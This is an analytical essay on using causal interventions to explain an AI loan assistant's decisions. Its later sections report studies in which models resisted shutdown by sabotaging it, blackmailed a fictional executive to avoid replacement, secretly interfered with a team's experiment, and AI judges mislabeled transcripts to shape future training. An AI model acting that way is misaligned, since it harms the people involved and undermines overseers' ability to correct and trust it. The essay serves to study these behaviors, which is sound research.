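If the assistant writes a letter to the applicant instead of picking a recommendation, there is no obvious runner-up to compare it with. One approach is to score the whole reply. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) adds up the log probability of each token in the reply, given the prompt and the reply so far, and divides the total among the words of the prompt. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps a stored reply fixed, masks chosen parts of the prompt, and divides the resulting change in the reply's score among the masked tokens, so their positive and negative shares add up to the whole change.

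These methods need no named alternative, but they still compare the exact wording with every other text the model could have written, including letters that refuse the loan in different words. Suppose the debt alone settled the verdict, and the reply reads "Decline, because of the two missed payments." Scoring the whole sentence would still give the file's line about missed payments a large share, because the reply repeats its words. With *DeltaTrace* an engineer could avoid that problem by scoring only the word "Decline", but this would still compare it with "Refuse" as well as with "Approve". To find out why the assistant refused the application rather than referring it, she would have to group whole letters by decision and count how often each decision appears with and without the missed payments in the file.

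## What counts as altering a consideration

Once the engineers have chosen a contrast, they have to decide how to change the missed payments. They could delete the line from the file, tell the assistant to ignore it, or write that the applicant always paid on time. These changes can lead to different recommendations, and each may change more than the engineers intended. The philosopher James Woodward set out the conditions a change must meet to reveal a cause.

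### Woodward's conditions

Woodward starts from the idea that we can change an effect by changing its cause. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an experiment in which some patients get a drug that does nothing itself. They recover faster than the other patients because they expect it to help, so a careless observer would call the drug a cause. To rule out such cases, we need a "surgical" change, which can affect the outcome only through the thing we are testing.

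Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock spelled this out in four conditions on an intervention I, which changes a variable X to test its effect on an outcome Y. In the loan example, I is the engineers' edit, X is what the file records about missed payments, and Y is the recommendation.

1. I must be the only cause of X. The bank's records normally determine the line about missed payments, and the edit has to override them completely.
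2. I must not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The drug trial fails here, because handing out the drug also raised the patients' expectations. A deletion that left a suspicious gap in the file would fail in the same way.
3. I must not itself have a cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. If the engineers edited only the files of high earners, income would affect both which files they edited and what the assistant recommended.
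4. I must leave the other causes of Y as they were, except for any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. The edit must not touch the debt.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a simpler definition. An intervention sets X to a value, cuts it off from its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. Pearl writes this as do(X = x), to distinguish setting a value from observing it. P(decline | two missed payments) is the share of applicants declined among those who have missed two payments, while P(decline | do(two missed payments)) is the share declined when someone writes two missed payments into applicants' files. Applicants who miss payments often have more debt, so the first share partly reflects their debt.

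On Woodward's approach, the effect of changing X from x′ to x is a difference between two outcomes in the same background circumstances B. Where chance plays a part, it is a difference between expected outcomes:

effect = E[Y | do(X = x), B] − E[Y | do(X = x′), B]

This is why the missed payments could account for 80 points in a file with little debt but only 5 in the first applicant's. Both figures are correct because each is measured against a different background.

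Philosophers call an alteration fat-handed when it changes several causes of the outcome at once, and soft when it influences a variable without taking full control of it. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that changes to people's psychology are likely to be both. For example, if a friend tells Amelie that Carol has left Chicago, Amelie may only half believe it, and she may also start to wonder why Carol didn't tell her. Eronen adds that psychologists can realistically hold other factors fixed only across groups, and that findings about groups don't justify conclusions about individuals. Engineers are better placed because they can run one model on one file as often as they like, but their edits can still be fat-handed or soft.

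### Six ways to change "two missed payments"

A third invented applicant has little debt. The applicant's file contains the line "Missed payments: 2" and also lists two late-payment fees and a poor credit score. The assistant can only approve or decline. The engineers try six changes, each time starting from the original file.

| Change | What the engineers do | Question it answers | Chance of "decline" (invented) |
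|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leave the file as it is | | 90% |
| Delete | Remove the line | What does the assistant do without this line? | 70% |
| Negate | Write "Missed payments: 0" | What does it do when the line records none? | 30% |
| Replace | Write "Missed payments: 1" | Does the number matter? | 80% |
| Instruct | Keep the line and add "Disregard missed payments" | Can it leave the line out of account when told to? | 60% |
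| Change the belief | Keep the line and add a note that a bank error produced it | Does the line matter only if the assistant treats it as accurate? | 15% |
| Edit the model's activations | Keep the file and change the numbers that encode missed payments | Does this internal state carry the effect? | 45% |

The measured effect of the missed payments can come out as 20 points with the deletion and 75 points with the note about the bank's error. Neither result is a measurement error. Deleting the line shows how the assistant treats an applicant it has less information about, and a lender might reasonably be wary of someone with no payment record. Writing "0" shows how it treats an applicant whose record looks clean, though here the late fees contradict the new line.

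Telling the assistant to disregard the line is a soft intervention. The line stays in the prompt and can still influence the answer, so Woodward's first condition fails. If the rate falls only to 60%, the assistant may be unable to ignore the line, or it may be relying on the late fees, which nobody told it to ignore. The result therefore depends on how well the assistant can follow the instruction as much as on how much weight it gives the missed payments.

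The note about the bank's error comes closest to changing Othello's mind about Desdemona. The line is still there, but the assistant now has grounds to treat it as false. Engineers could also try to change the assistant's belief by retraining the model on documents about the bank's unreliable records. (By "belief" we mean only whatever state of the model makes it treat a line as accurate.) Retraining would alter the weights the model uses for every file, so it would be much more fat-handed than a note in one file.

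If the clerk wants to know whether the assistant would have refused this applicant with a clean record, the engineers should write "0" and make the rest of the file consistent with it.

### Clues left behind

The deletion in the table had a small effect because the assistant could infer the missed payments from the late fees and the credit score. Whether the engineers should change those too depends on what they mean by X. Suppose the bank's software calculates the score from the payment history. If X is the applicant's payment history, X affects the recommendation partly through the score, so the engineers should change the history and let the software produce a new file. If X is only the line of text, the score is a separate cause and they should leave it as it was.

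An experiment on AI judges, which are models that grade the behavior of other models, contained clues of this kind. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". The standard prompt included the statement that developers would use transcripts with that label as negative examples, to discourage similar behavior in future models. A reversed version attached that consequence to the label "compliant", and a third version left the statement out. The researchers called each judge 90 times with each version.

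With the standard sentence, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. The rate fell to 16.7% when the stated consequence was reversed, and to 27.8% without the sentence. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. Since the transcripts stayed the same, the stated use of the label caused the difference. Other companies' models gave the wrong label in 1.1% to 14.4% of calls with the standard sentence, but the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so the comparison is weak evidence about which company's judges are more reliable.

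Lynch and colleagues point out that after they deleted the sentence, the prompt still described the judge as a classifier in a training pipeline, so the judge could guess that its labels had consequences. When they removed that description too, the results were noisy but gave some evidence that the remaining errors did not come from such guesses. They also inspected wrong labels from the version without the sentence and found that the judges mostly exploited loopholes in the grading rule, for instance by counting a refusal as compliance with some higher instruction.

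Reversing a consideration avoids the problem of leftover clues, because the new sentence overrides whatever the model might have guessed. But it also adds an opposing reason. For Mythos Preview, removing the incentive to mislabel lowered the error rate by about 58 points, and adding an incentive to label correctly lowered it by another 11. An engineer who ran only the reversed version would have attributed all 69 points to the original sentence.

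An easier check for the loan file is to show the assistant the altered version in a separate run and ask it to guess how many payments the applicant missed. If it usually guesses two, the deletion has failed.

### Extra information in the edit

An edit can also add a new consideration. From a note about a bank error, the assistant can learn that the payments weren't late, but it may also infer that the bank owes the applicant an apology, which might incline it towards approval. The standard remedy is a placebo edit, which resembles the real one but leaves out the part under test.

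*CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models forecast events in a simulated world of cities and governments, pairs real edits with placebos of the same type. One pair removes the same number of cities, but large ones in one version and small ones in the other. Another raises a trait by 90 in the real edit and by 3 in the placebo. Every edit also has a matching unedited prompt. For the loan file, a suitable placebo might be a note of the same length about a bank error in the applicant's phone number. Rastogi's irrelevant sentence about a rival candidate served as a placebo too.

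The problem grows when another model writes the edits. Suppose the file includes a long letter from the applicant, and the engineers ask a second language model to remove any mention of the missed payments. The model may also improve the grammar, soften the tone, or drop a sentence about a lost job. Earlier researchers often had people write the edits, though MiCE already used a language model. For CEBaB, a 2022 dataset, crowd workers rewrote restaurant reviews to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the food or the service, and other workers rated the results.

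The check is to have the second model rewrite the letter twice, once keeping the missed payments and once removing them. Suppose the assistant declines 90% of the time with the original letter, 84% with the rewrite that keeps the missed payments, and 30% with the rewrite that omits them (again, invented figures). Then the missed payments account for 54 points, and the rewriting itself for 6. This detects changes that the second model makes in both rewrites, but someone has to read the letters to find changes it makes only when removing the missed payments, such as dropping the lost job because it explained them.

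Lynch and colleagues faced a related difficulty because most of their case studies were long simulations in which one model played both the user and the environment of the model under test, so no two runs were alike. The labelling experiment needed only one reply from the judge, so they could hold the transcript fixed and change a single sentence. They consider it a cleaner test for that reason.

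### Inputs the model would not normally see

A file that lists "Missed payments: 0" next to two late-payment fees contradicts itself, and if the assistant refuses that applicant, it may be reacting to the contradiction. In the extreme case, an edit stops the model from working properly, and a simple count of bad behavior can hide this. *Blackmail at 8 billion parameters* (2026) tested whether several small models would behave worse after a few permissive sentences were added to their instructions. The rate of bad behavior for one of them, Llama 3 8B, stayed at 0%, but the model had begun to write incoherent text. The paper attributes the 0% rate to the model's limited capability, not to restraint.

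So the engineers should read some of the outputs as well as counting refusals. They can also compare the altered file with real files from the bank. If no real applicant has late fees and a spotless record, they are testing the assistant on a case it was never meant to handle.

### Edits inside the model

The engineers can leave the file unchanged and edit the model's activations instead. In a common version of this method, called patching, they run the model on two files, one with missed payments and one without, and copy some of the activations at one layer from the second run into the first. The input still includes the missed payments, but from that layer on, the model computes partly with activations from the file without them.

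In simple cases, an edit to a network's internal state can be very precise. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026), researchers edited small networks they had trained to manipulate sequences of letters. They changed only part of the vector that encoded a sequence, and the edits achieved near-perfect accuracy across tasks and types of network. They left out networks that spread a sequence over several vectors, because each of those vectors held about one letter and an edit would have overwritten the whole vector.

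Altering a consideration is harder in large models. In *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on tasks where the time or a set of permissions determined which option the model should choose. Two kinds of internal edit raised the number of correct choices from 35 to 119 out of 128, and from 33 to 114. When the researchers recombined the same facts and option names in new ways, the gains disappeared, and the model more often picked names that had been correct before. The edits also did little to improve its separate judgements of whether an option was eligible.

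An edit fails Woodward's conditions if it changes the outcome by a route that bypasses X, the consideration being tested. For example, an engineer might label an edit "no missed payments" when it only pushes the model towards the word "approve". If the assistant then approves the loan, that is not evidence that missed payments had anything to do with the refusal. Sun and Kazakov had more success with a patch in an early layer, applied where the model was processing the relevant fact. The patch changed 50 of 64 judgements that depended on the fact and harmed only one of 64 that did not, but the model's complete actions were still not reliably correct.

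Edits can also affect more than their target. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which edits a model's internal features to strengthen its use of a particular language, warns that such edits are local but not perfectly isolated. One set of activations can encode several things, and later layers may amplify or weaken the change. It is therefore sensible to claim only that a specific edit, made in a specific way, had the observed effect.

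Random edits of the same size serve as a control. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) compares removing parts of a model's weights with random removals matched for size and with disturbances matched for their effect on the activations. It also records how much each edit had removed before the model generated any text. Without these comparisons, a drop in performance might reflect only general damage to the network. Tracing how a consideration reaches the answer requires further methods, but they rely on the same kind of edits and share their faults.

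### Why some models resisted shutdown

The same questions arise when people want to know why an AI agent did something alarming. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a much-cited experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. The shutdown would also have stopped them finishing the task, so either a wish to survive or a wish to finish the task could explain what they did.

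Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tried to separate the two in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition. They counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the step that would shut it down.

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% |
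| Shutdown takes precedence over the task, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| As above, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% looks worse than it is because the strict definition also counted a model as non-compliant if it first tried to submit its answers early. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

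The researchers set all of these conditions, so the differences show that the model's behavior depended on the instructions and on the timing of the shutdown. It is less clear which part of the instructions mattered, because the clarified version both gave the shutdown precedence and explained how to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the explanation after noticing that the model sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from correcting that misunderstanding. Testing each sentence alone would have separated the two effects.

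The threat to wipe the model is also fat-handed. Rajamanoharan and Nanda describe it as raising the stakes to provoke any survival instinct, while Thorstad describes it as telling the model the reason for the shutdown. The message did both, and the two changes could have opposite effects, since having something to lose may make the model resist, while knowing the reason may make the request seem more reasonable.

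The last row of the table is the most useful. It keeps the original wording and the shutdown but removes the conflict with the task. If avoiding shutdown had been a sufficient reason to resist, we would expect at least some resistance, and there was none. This is evidence against the model valuing survival as an end in itself, at least in this environment, though it may not have taken the threat seriously.

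The experiment does less to establish that ambiguity was the cause. One commenter on the study suggested that the models saw how avoiding shutdown would help them finish the task, but gave more weight to explicit instructions. On that view, the clarified instructions gave the models a stronger reason to comply, without clearing up any confusion or removing the reason to resist. Both accounts predict 100% in the third row and in the last, where resisting would no longer help with the task. The researchers replied that resisting shutdown to finish the present task is different from having a general drive to survive, and that their results did not rule out the general drive. The commenter was still worried about task-driven resistance, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off.

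Wording made a large difference. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A clearer version of the instruction left Grok 4 at 67%, and one saying that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" brought it down to 2%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the prompts they had written themselves. "Clarifying the instructions" can therefore mean several different alterations, and testing only the first would have led to the wrong conclusion about Grok 4.

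Rajamanoharan and Nanda also examined the model's written reasoning. In 33% of the non-compliant runs with the original instructions, and 89% of those with the advance warning, it included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Examining the reasoning doesn't alter a consideration. Because these figures cover only non-compliant runs, we can't conclude from them that the speculation made non-compliance more likely. The reasoning did help in deciding what to alter, because in those runs it kept returning to the unfinished task.

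### Why some models turned to blackmail

Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment also involved two considerations. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* (2026), the researchers put a model in charge of email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to take it offline and came across compromising information about him. Models threatened to expose him in up to 96% of runs.

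The researchers varied whether the company planned to replace the model and whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's new direction. According to DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a law firm's account of the study, either the threat of replacement or the goal conflict alone was enough to trigger harmful behavior, and the models behaved ethically when both were removed. These changes count as alterations because the researchers decided what each version of the scenario contained.

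A threat of replacement could easily imply a conflict of goals if the model supposes that its successor will pursue different ones. To prevent this, the researchers wrote in the emails that the new system had the same priorities. Most models blackmailed the executive anyway. The Anthropic researchers report that some models doubted this assurance, and that they could not tell how much of the behavior came from a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning or suspicion of the set-up, in a passage another commenter quoted in the discussion of the shutdown experiment. The researchers therefore could not be sure that changing the emails had changed what the models believed.

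In *Blackmail at 8 billion parameters*, researchers ran the same scenario on smaller models, 100 times per condition.

| Condition | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat and goal conflict | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma and Ministral showed the behavior only when both considerations were present, whereas either one was enough for the larger models. The Llama figures are too low to support a conclusion, because a model with a true rate of 3% would produce no cases in 100 runs about one time in twenty. The differences between models are only correlational. Ministral 8B blackmailed in 18% of runs with both pressures, while Llama 3 8B, which is about the same size, never did. The researchers attribute such gaps to training, but the models differ in many ways and nobody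 altered the training of either.

The researchers also recorded how often the models mentioned using the compromising information in their reasoning. With the goal conflict alone, Gemma mentioned it in 90% of runs but never went through with a threat. *AM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of behavior, sorts cases by perceived threat, perceived opportunity and reasoning, a scheme borrowed from research on fraud. In those terms, the four conditions varied the pressure on the model and left the opportunity in place. The original study's results hold for a similarly restricted background, in which the models had no ethical way to achieve their goals.

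Changing the instructions also had large effects. A line telling the model not to jeopardise human safety lowered the rate from 96% to 37% in the 2025 study, and roughly halved it in Gemma and Ministral. Permissive instructions raised Ministral's rate from 18% to 68% and Gemma's from 28% to 61%. But the permissive text also mentioned personal information about key people, so it may have drawn attention to the opportunity as well as giving permission. Another model, Phi-4, considered using the information in 56% of runs with the permissive text and 23% without it, but acted on the idea only once.

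*Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* (2026) varied the audit probability stated in the instructions from 0 to 95% in five steps. Harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 percentage points across three frontier models. Instructions that give a probability of zero still mention audits, so comparing them with instructions that give higher figures isolates the effect of the number better than adding or removing the whole sentence would.

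The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has since traced the behavior to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, which later training had failed to counteract. Even if this is right, the text is an explanatory reason, as oversleeping was for the man who missed his lecture, and we can't tell from it which consideration in the emails moved the model. The support for this explanation is also indirect. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) reports that stories about AIs behaving admirably, along with documents about the principles Claude should follow, improved its behavior. That shows that new training material can change the behavior, but the researchers did not remove the old material to see whether the behavior disappeared too.

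According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the original evaluation. Researchers therefore can't use the scenario to find out what moves these models, because a blackmail rate of zero can't fall when they remove the threat. A score of zero also doesn't show that the underlying tendency is gone. Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the evaluation reduced blackmail without improving the model's results on a separate assessment of its behavior.

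Lynch and colleagues therefore looked for new scenarios in 2026. In one, an AI research agent objected to an experiment its team had decided to run. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In 12 of the 20 it remarked that the situation might be a test, and it interfered in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8. The researchers call this weak evidence, and it is a correlation, since the model raised the suspicion itself and whatever prompted it may also have affected what the model did. Altering the suspicion would mean telling some copies of the model that they were in a test, as the *Deterrence* researchers did in one condition.

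## Choices that vary by chance

Random draws can lead a language model to answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the question "Would the assistant have declined without the missed payments?" can mean two things. A bank that wants to know how its system treats people in general is asking whether removing the missed payments would lower the probability of a refusal. An applicant who was refused is asking whether, in that one case, the assistant would have written something else with the same random draws but no missed payments in the file.

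### Measuring a change in probability

The assistant declines the first applicant 95% of the time with the missed payments in the file and 90% without them. If the engineers run each version once, the recommendations will differ about 14% of the time, but two runs of the original file will also differ almost 10% of the time. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that removing the missed payments had any effect.

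The engineers have to compare rates over many runs. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of runs they need of each version is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a difference of this size if it exists. Distinguishing a 95% rate from a 90% rate takes about 430 runs of each version by this formula. For an applicant with missed payments and little debt, where the rates are 90% and 10%, fewer than ten runs of each version are enough. With 100 runs per version, the number used in the blackmail tests on smaller models, the margin of error for the first applicant would be about plus or minus seven points, which is larger than the five-point effect.

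If the assistant gives its verdict first and the engineers can see the model's probabilities, they need only one run of each version to get the 95% and the 90%. If it writes out its reasoning first, they have to do many complete runs of each version and count the verdicts.

### Why temperature zero hides the shift

A common way to remove chance is to set the temperature to zero. The software divides the tokens' scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely. If the invented table gives the rates at a temperature of 1, and "decline" and "approve" are the only options, then at 0.5 the 95% rate of declining becomes 99.7% and the 90% rate becomes 98.8%. The gap shrinks from five points to about one. At zero the software always writes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. The assistant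 then declines both versions every time, and the missed payments seem to have no effect.

Testing at temperature zero can also exaggerate the effect of a change. If a change lowered the chance of a refusal from 51% to 49%, the assistant would go from always refusing to never refusing.

If the bank runs the assistant at temperature zero, the engineers should test it that way, because those are the decisions its customers get. But they would learn only what the assistant decides on each file, not how close it was to deciding the other way. If the model writes out its reasoning, they would also see only one of the many lines of reasoning it could have produced.

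### The probability that this refusal depended on the missed payments

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, which fits the applicant's question. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without some factor, given that the factor was present and the outcome did happen. Here it is the probability that the assistant would not have declined without the missed payments, given that they were in the file and the assistant did decline.

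Counting refusals can't settle this number, because the counts don't reveal what the same run would have produced from the other file. Tian and Pearl show that the counts do limit it. If nothing influences both the factor and the outcome, which holds when the engineers edit the file themselves, then

(p₁ − p₂) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₂) / p₁

where p₁ is the rate of refusal with the factor and p₂ the rate without it. (If p₂ is larger than p₁, the lower limit is zero.) For the first applicant the limits are 0.05/0.95, about 5%, and 0.10/0.95, about 11%.

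To see where they come from, suppose there are 100 sets of random draws, each of which fixes what the assistant would write for either version of the file. With the original file, 95 sets lead to a refusal. With the missed payments removed, 90 do. At one extreme, the ten sets that now avoid a refusal include the five that avoided one with the original file, so the change prevents only five refusals. At the other, all ten come from the 95 that originally led to a refusal, so the change prevents ten refusals but causes one in each of the five sets that originally avoided it.

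That second possibility sounds perverse, and the assumption of monotonicity rules it out. Under monotonicity, removing the missed payments never turns an approval into a refusal, so the probability of necessity is exactly the lower limit. But the assumption isn't obviously true of an assistant that writes out its reasoning. On some runs, the missed payments might prompt it to look for an excuse in the file and find a recent pay rise that it would otherwise have passed over.

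For the applicant with missed payments and little debt, the limits are 89% and 100%. That applicant's refusal very probably depended on the missed payments, while the first applicant's very probably did not. Tian and Pearl connect this to a test that courts have often used, which asks whether an exposure more than doubled the risk of an injury. If it did, the probability of necessity is above one half. The test is conservative, because the probability can be above one half even when the risk less than doubled.

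González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, also used the probability of necessity, but to test how well language models reason about what depends on what in arithmetic. They asked GPT models whether numbers were divisible by 6, and what the answer would be if a number were divisible by 3. From GPT-4's answers they calculated a probability of necessity of 0.984 for divisibility by 3, where the true value is 1. This does not measure which considerations GPT-4's own answers depended on.

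### Replaying the same draws

A computer can store its random draws and use them again, which is impossible with the chance events in a patient's illness. The usual way to do this for language models is the Gumbel-max method. For each possible token, the software draws a random number from a lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's score. It then writes the token with the highest total. This method picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

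Suppose again that the assistant can only decline or approve. With the first applicant's file, "decline" scores 2.94 higher than "approve", which gives a 95% chance of a refusal. Without the missed payments, the lead is 2.20 and the chance is 90%. If the engineers remove the missed payments and replay the same noise, a refusal becomes an approval only when the noise favoured "approve" by between 2.20 and 2.94. That happens in five of every 100 runs, or 5.3% of the 95 refusals, which is Tian and Pearl's lower limit.

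Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, stress that reusing the original noise differs from running an altered model with new noise, which shows what the model tends to write but not what a given text would have been. When nobody stored the original noise, their procedure draws noise that would have produced the text and reuses it with the altered model.

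They tried this on models that other techniques had already edited. One edit was supposed to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris and generated each one's counterpart from the edited model. Only 54.6% of the counterparts mentioned Rome, and many changed other details as well. A sentence in which Bernard le Gendre founded the Louvre in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian founded it in 1108. Some of these changes are side effects of the edit, and others come from the way models write. A model computes each word from the text before it, so once one word differs, the two versions drift apart even with identical noise. A letter to the applicant would drift in the same way, so the engineers would do better to compare verdicts than wording.

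### Three recommendations and three answers

Replaying the noise gave a reasonable answer with two possible outcomes, but with three or more the answer can depend on the kind of noise. Oberst and Sontag (2019) show this with four outcomes in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, and a loan assistant example needs only three. Suppose the assistant declines a fourth invented applicant 50% of the time, refers them 30% of the time and approves them 20% of the time. Without the missed payments, it declines them 20% of the time, refers them 30% and approves them 50%.

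One simple way to sample is to lay the options along a line, give each a stretch as long as its probability, and choose the option at a random point. The order of the options doesn't affect how often each comes up, but it greatly affects which one is chosen when the engineers change the file and keep the same point. The table shows what would have happened to the applicants the assistant declined.

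| How the software samples | Still declined | Referred | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in the order decline, refer, approve | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Line in the order decline, approve, refer | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Gumbel noise | 40% | 14% | 46% |

For each file, all three methods produce each recommendation at the same rate, so counting recommendations cannot distinguish them. But under the second method, 60% of refused applicants would have got a loan without the missed payments, compared with none under the first.

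Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude odd results. It allows an alteration to replace the actual outcome with another only if the alteration multiplied the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the actual one's. With two outcomes, this implies monotonicity. Gumbel noise satisfies the condition, but so do both lines in this example, so the condition can't be used to choose between them. Ravfogel and colleagues give a further argument for Gumbel noise. If every option gets a fixed score plus its own independent noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen, then with more than two options only Gumbel noise yields a language model's probabilities. Psychologists and economists have long modelled human choice this way, following Louis Thurstone's work in the 1920s. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this as an appeal to precedent,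 and accept that other mechanisms are possible.

Unlike a patient, the assistant has a programmed sampler, so the engineers could look up which method it uses. That would settle what the same draws would have produced, but if the software samples by placing the tokens along a line, the answer would depend on the order in which a programmer listed them. It would be strange to tell an applicant on that basis that she would have got a loan. It is safer to report that at least about 60% of these refusals would not have happened without the missed payments, and that how many would have become approvals depends on an assumption. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the limits of Tian and Pearl to cases with more than two outcomes, which avoids choosing a kind of noise but gives a range instead of a number.

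### Raising the chance of something without causing it

Philosophers have proposed that causation is a matter of probability. The simplest version, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (2002), is that causes raise the probabilities of their effects, all else being equal. This fits the first reading of the question. The missed payments raise the chance of a refusal from 90% to 95% with everything else in the file the same, so on this account they are a cause of refusals.

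The phrase "all else being equal" deals with one kind of counterexample. People who cough a lot are more likely to develop lung cancer, but the cough doesn't cause the cancer, since smoking causes both. If we compare only smokers, coughing should no longer raise the probability of cancer.

A second kind of case is harder. Suppose two children throw stones at a window, and each hits half the time. The first child's stone smashes the window and the second's misses. The second throw raised the chance of a broken window from 50% to 75%, but it did not break this one. The comparison is not confounded, because the second throw really did make a breakage more likely. Causes can also lower the probability of their effects. In a well-known example, a squirrel kicks a golf ball away from the hole, but the ball bounces off a tree and drops in.

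The stones example shows why the two readings can differ. Missed payments may tend to produce refusals and still have played no part in a particular refusal, because the assistant might have reached it entirely through the debt. Tian and Pearl's limits give a rough idea of how often this happens, since they imply that at least 89% of the first applicant's refusals would have happened without the missed payments. The missed payments may still have contributed to some of those refusals, as one of two sufficient reasons, but the limits don't determine how many.

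### Resampling the written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, each sentence depends partly on random draws and affects what follows. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should study the range of texts a model could have written, rather than just one. They cut the reasoning off just before a chosen sentence, let the model continue from there 100 times, and compare the decisions it reaches with those it reaches when the sentence stays.

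Without this step, it is easy to mistake correlation for causation, as with coughs and cancer. In a test where a small model screened job applications, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time. Its measured effect was tiny, because the earlier reasoning had already determined both the sentence and the rejection.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to a version of Anthropic's blackmail scenario. They took 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail from each of four open models. Models often restate an idea after someone removes it, so the researchers resampled until the idea stayed out of the whole text and counted the attempts. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, usually within four attempts. Removing them barely changed what the models did.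 The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, was between 0.001 and 0.003. With two outcomes near even odds, that would be a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

The researchers suggest that the models wrote the remarks about survival to justify a course they were already taking. They call this a null finding rather than definitive evidence, because a model's internal states may differ from what it writes. Removing a remark about survival also leaves the emails about the shutdown in the prompt, where they can still influence every later sentence. The experiment therefore shows that writing the remark made little difference, but it does not show whether the threat of shutdown did.

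Macar and colleagues also compared ways of altering the text. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, and sentences taken from other runs or other models, had little effect on the decision. Replacements that the model had produced at that point, and that the researchers selected for their meaning, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Since a model computes each new word from the text before it, the difference must come from the wording. The model's own sentences fitted what came before, while the others often had no effect on the text that followed or were soon overridden by it. An engineer who pasted "but missed payments do not matter" into the assistant's reasoning and saw no change could easily underestimate how much the reasoning matters.

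In another experiment, the prompt for a multiple-choice question included a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a piece of reasoning that reached the wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening sentences, first one, then two, and so on, into a prompt with no hint, and sampled 100 answers each time. The rate of the wrong answer usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often introduces second thoughts, was 30% rarer when the model had seen a hint. If a postcode affected the loan assistant in this way, removing any one sentence of its reasoning might barely change the decision, even though the postcode had shifted the odds at every step.

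Resampling draws new random numbers after each change, so it measures how the change affects the probabilities of different outputs. A later method, *Gumbel Machine* (2026), reuses the original numbers. It records the noise behind a piece of student writing, changes the prompt to ask for work of a different score, and replays the noise to produce a similar text at the new level. An adjustable setting controls how strongly the old noise affects the new text. This is useful for making realistic examples, but the noise must stay at full strength to show what a particular run would have produced.

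### Whether a random draw is a choice

Some philosophers doubt that language models choose at all, because chance plays a role in what they output. Keshet argues that an agent is morally responsible only if it can commit itself to an action and regard the action as its own. He holds that this requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and that language models have none. In his view, random sampling is not a choice between alternatives, though it may look like one, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He extends this to models that write out several lines of reasoning and pick one, since they pick by likelihood, consistency or an outside score and do not weigh the alternatives as reasons.

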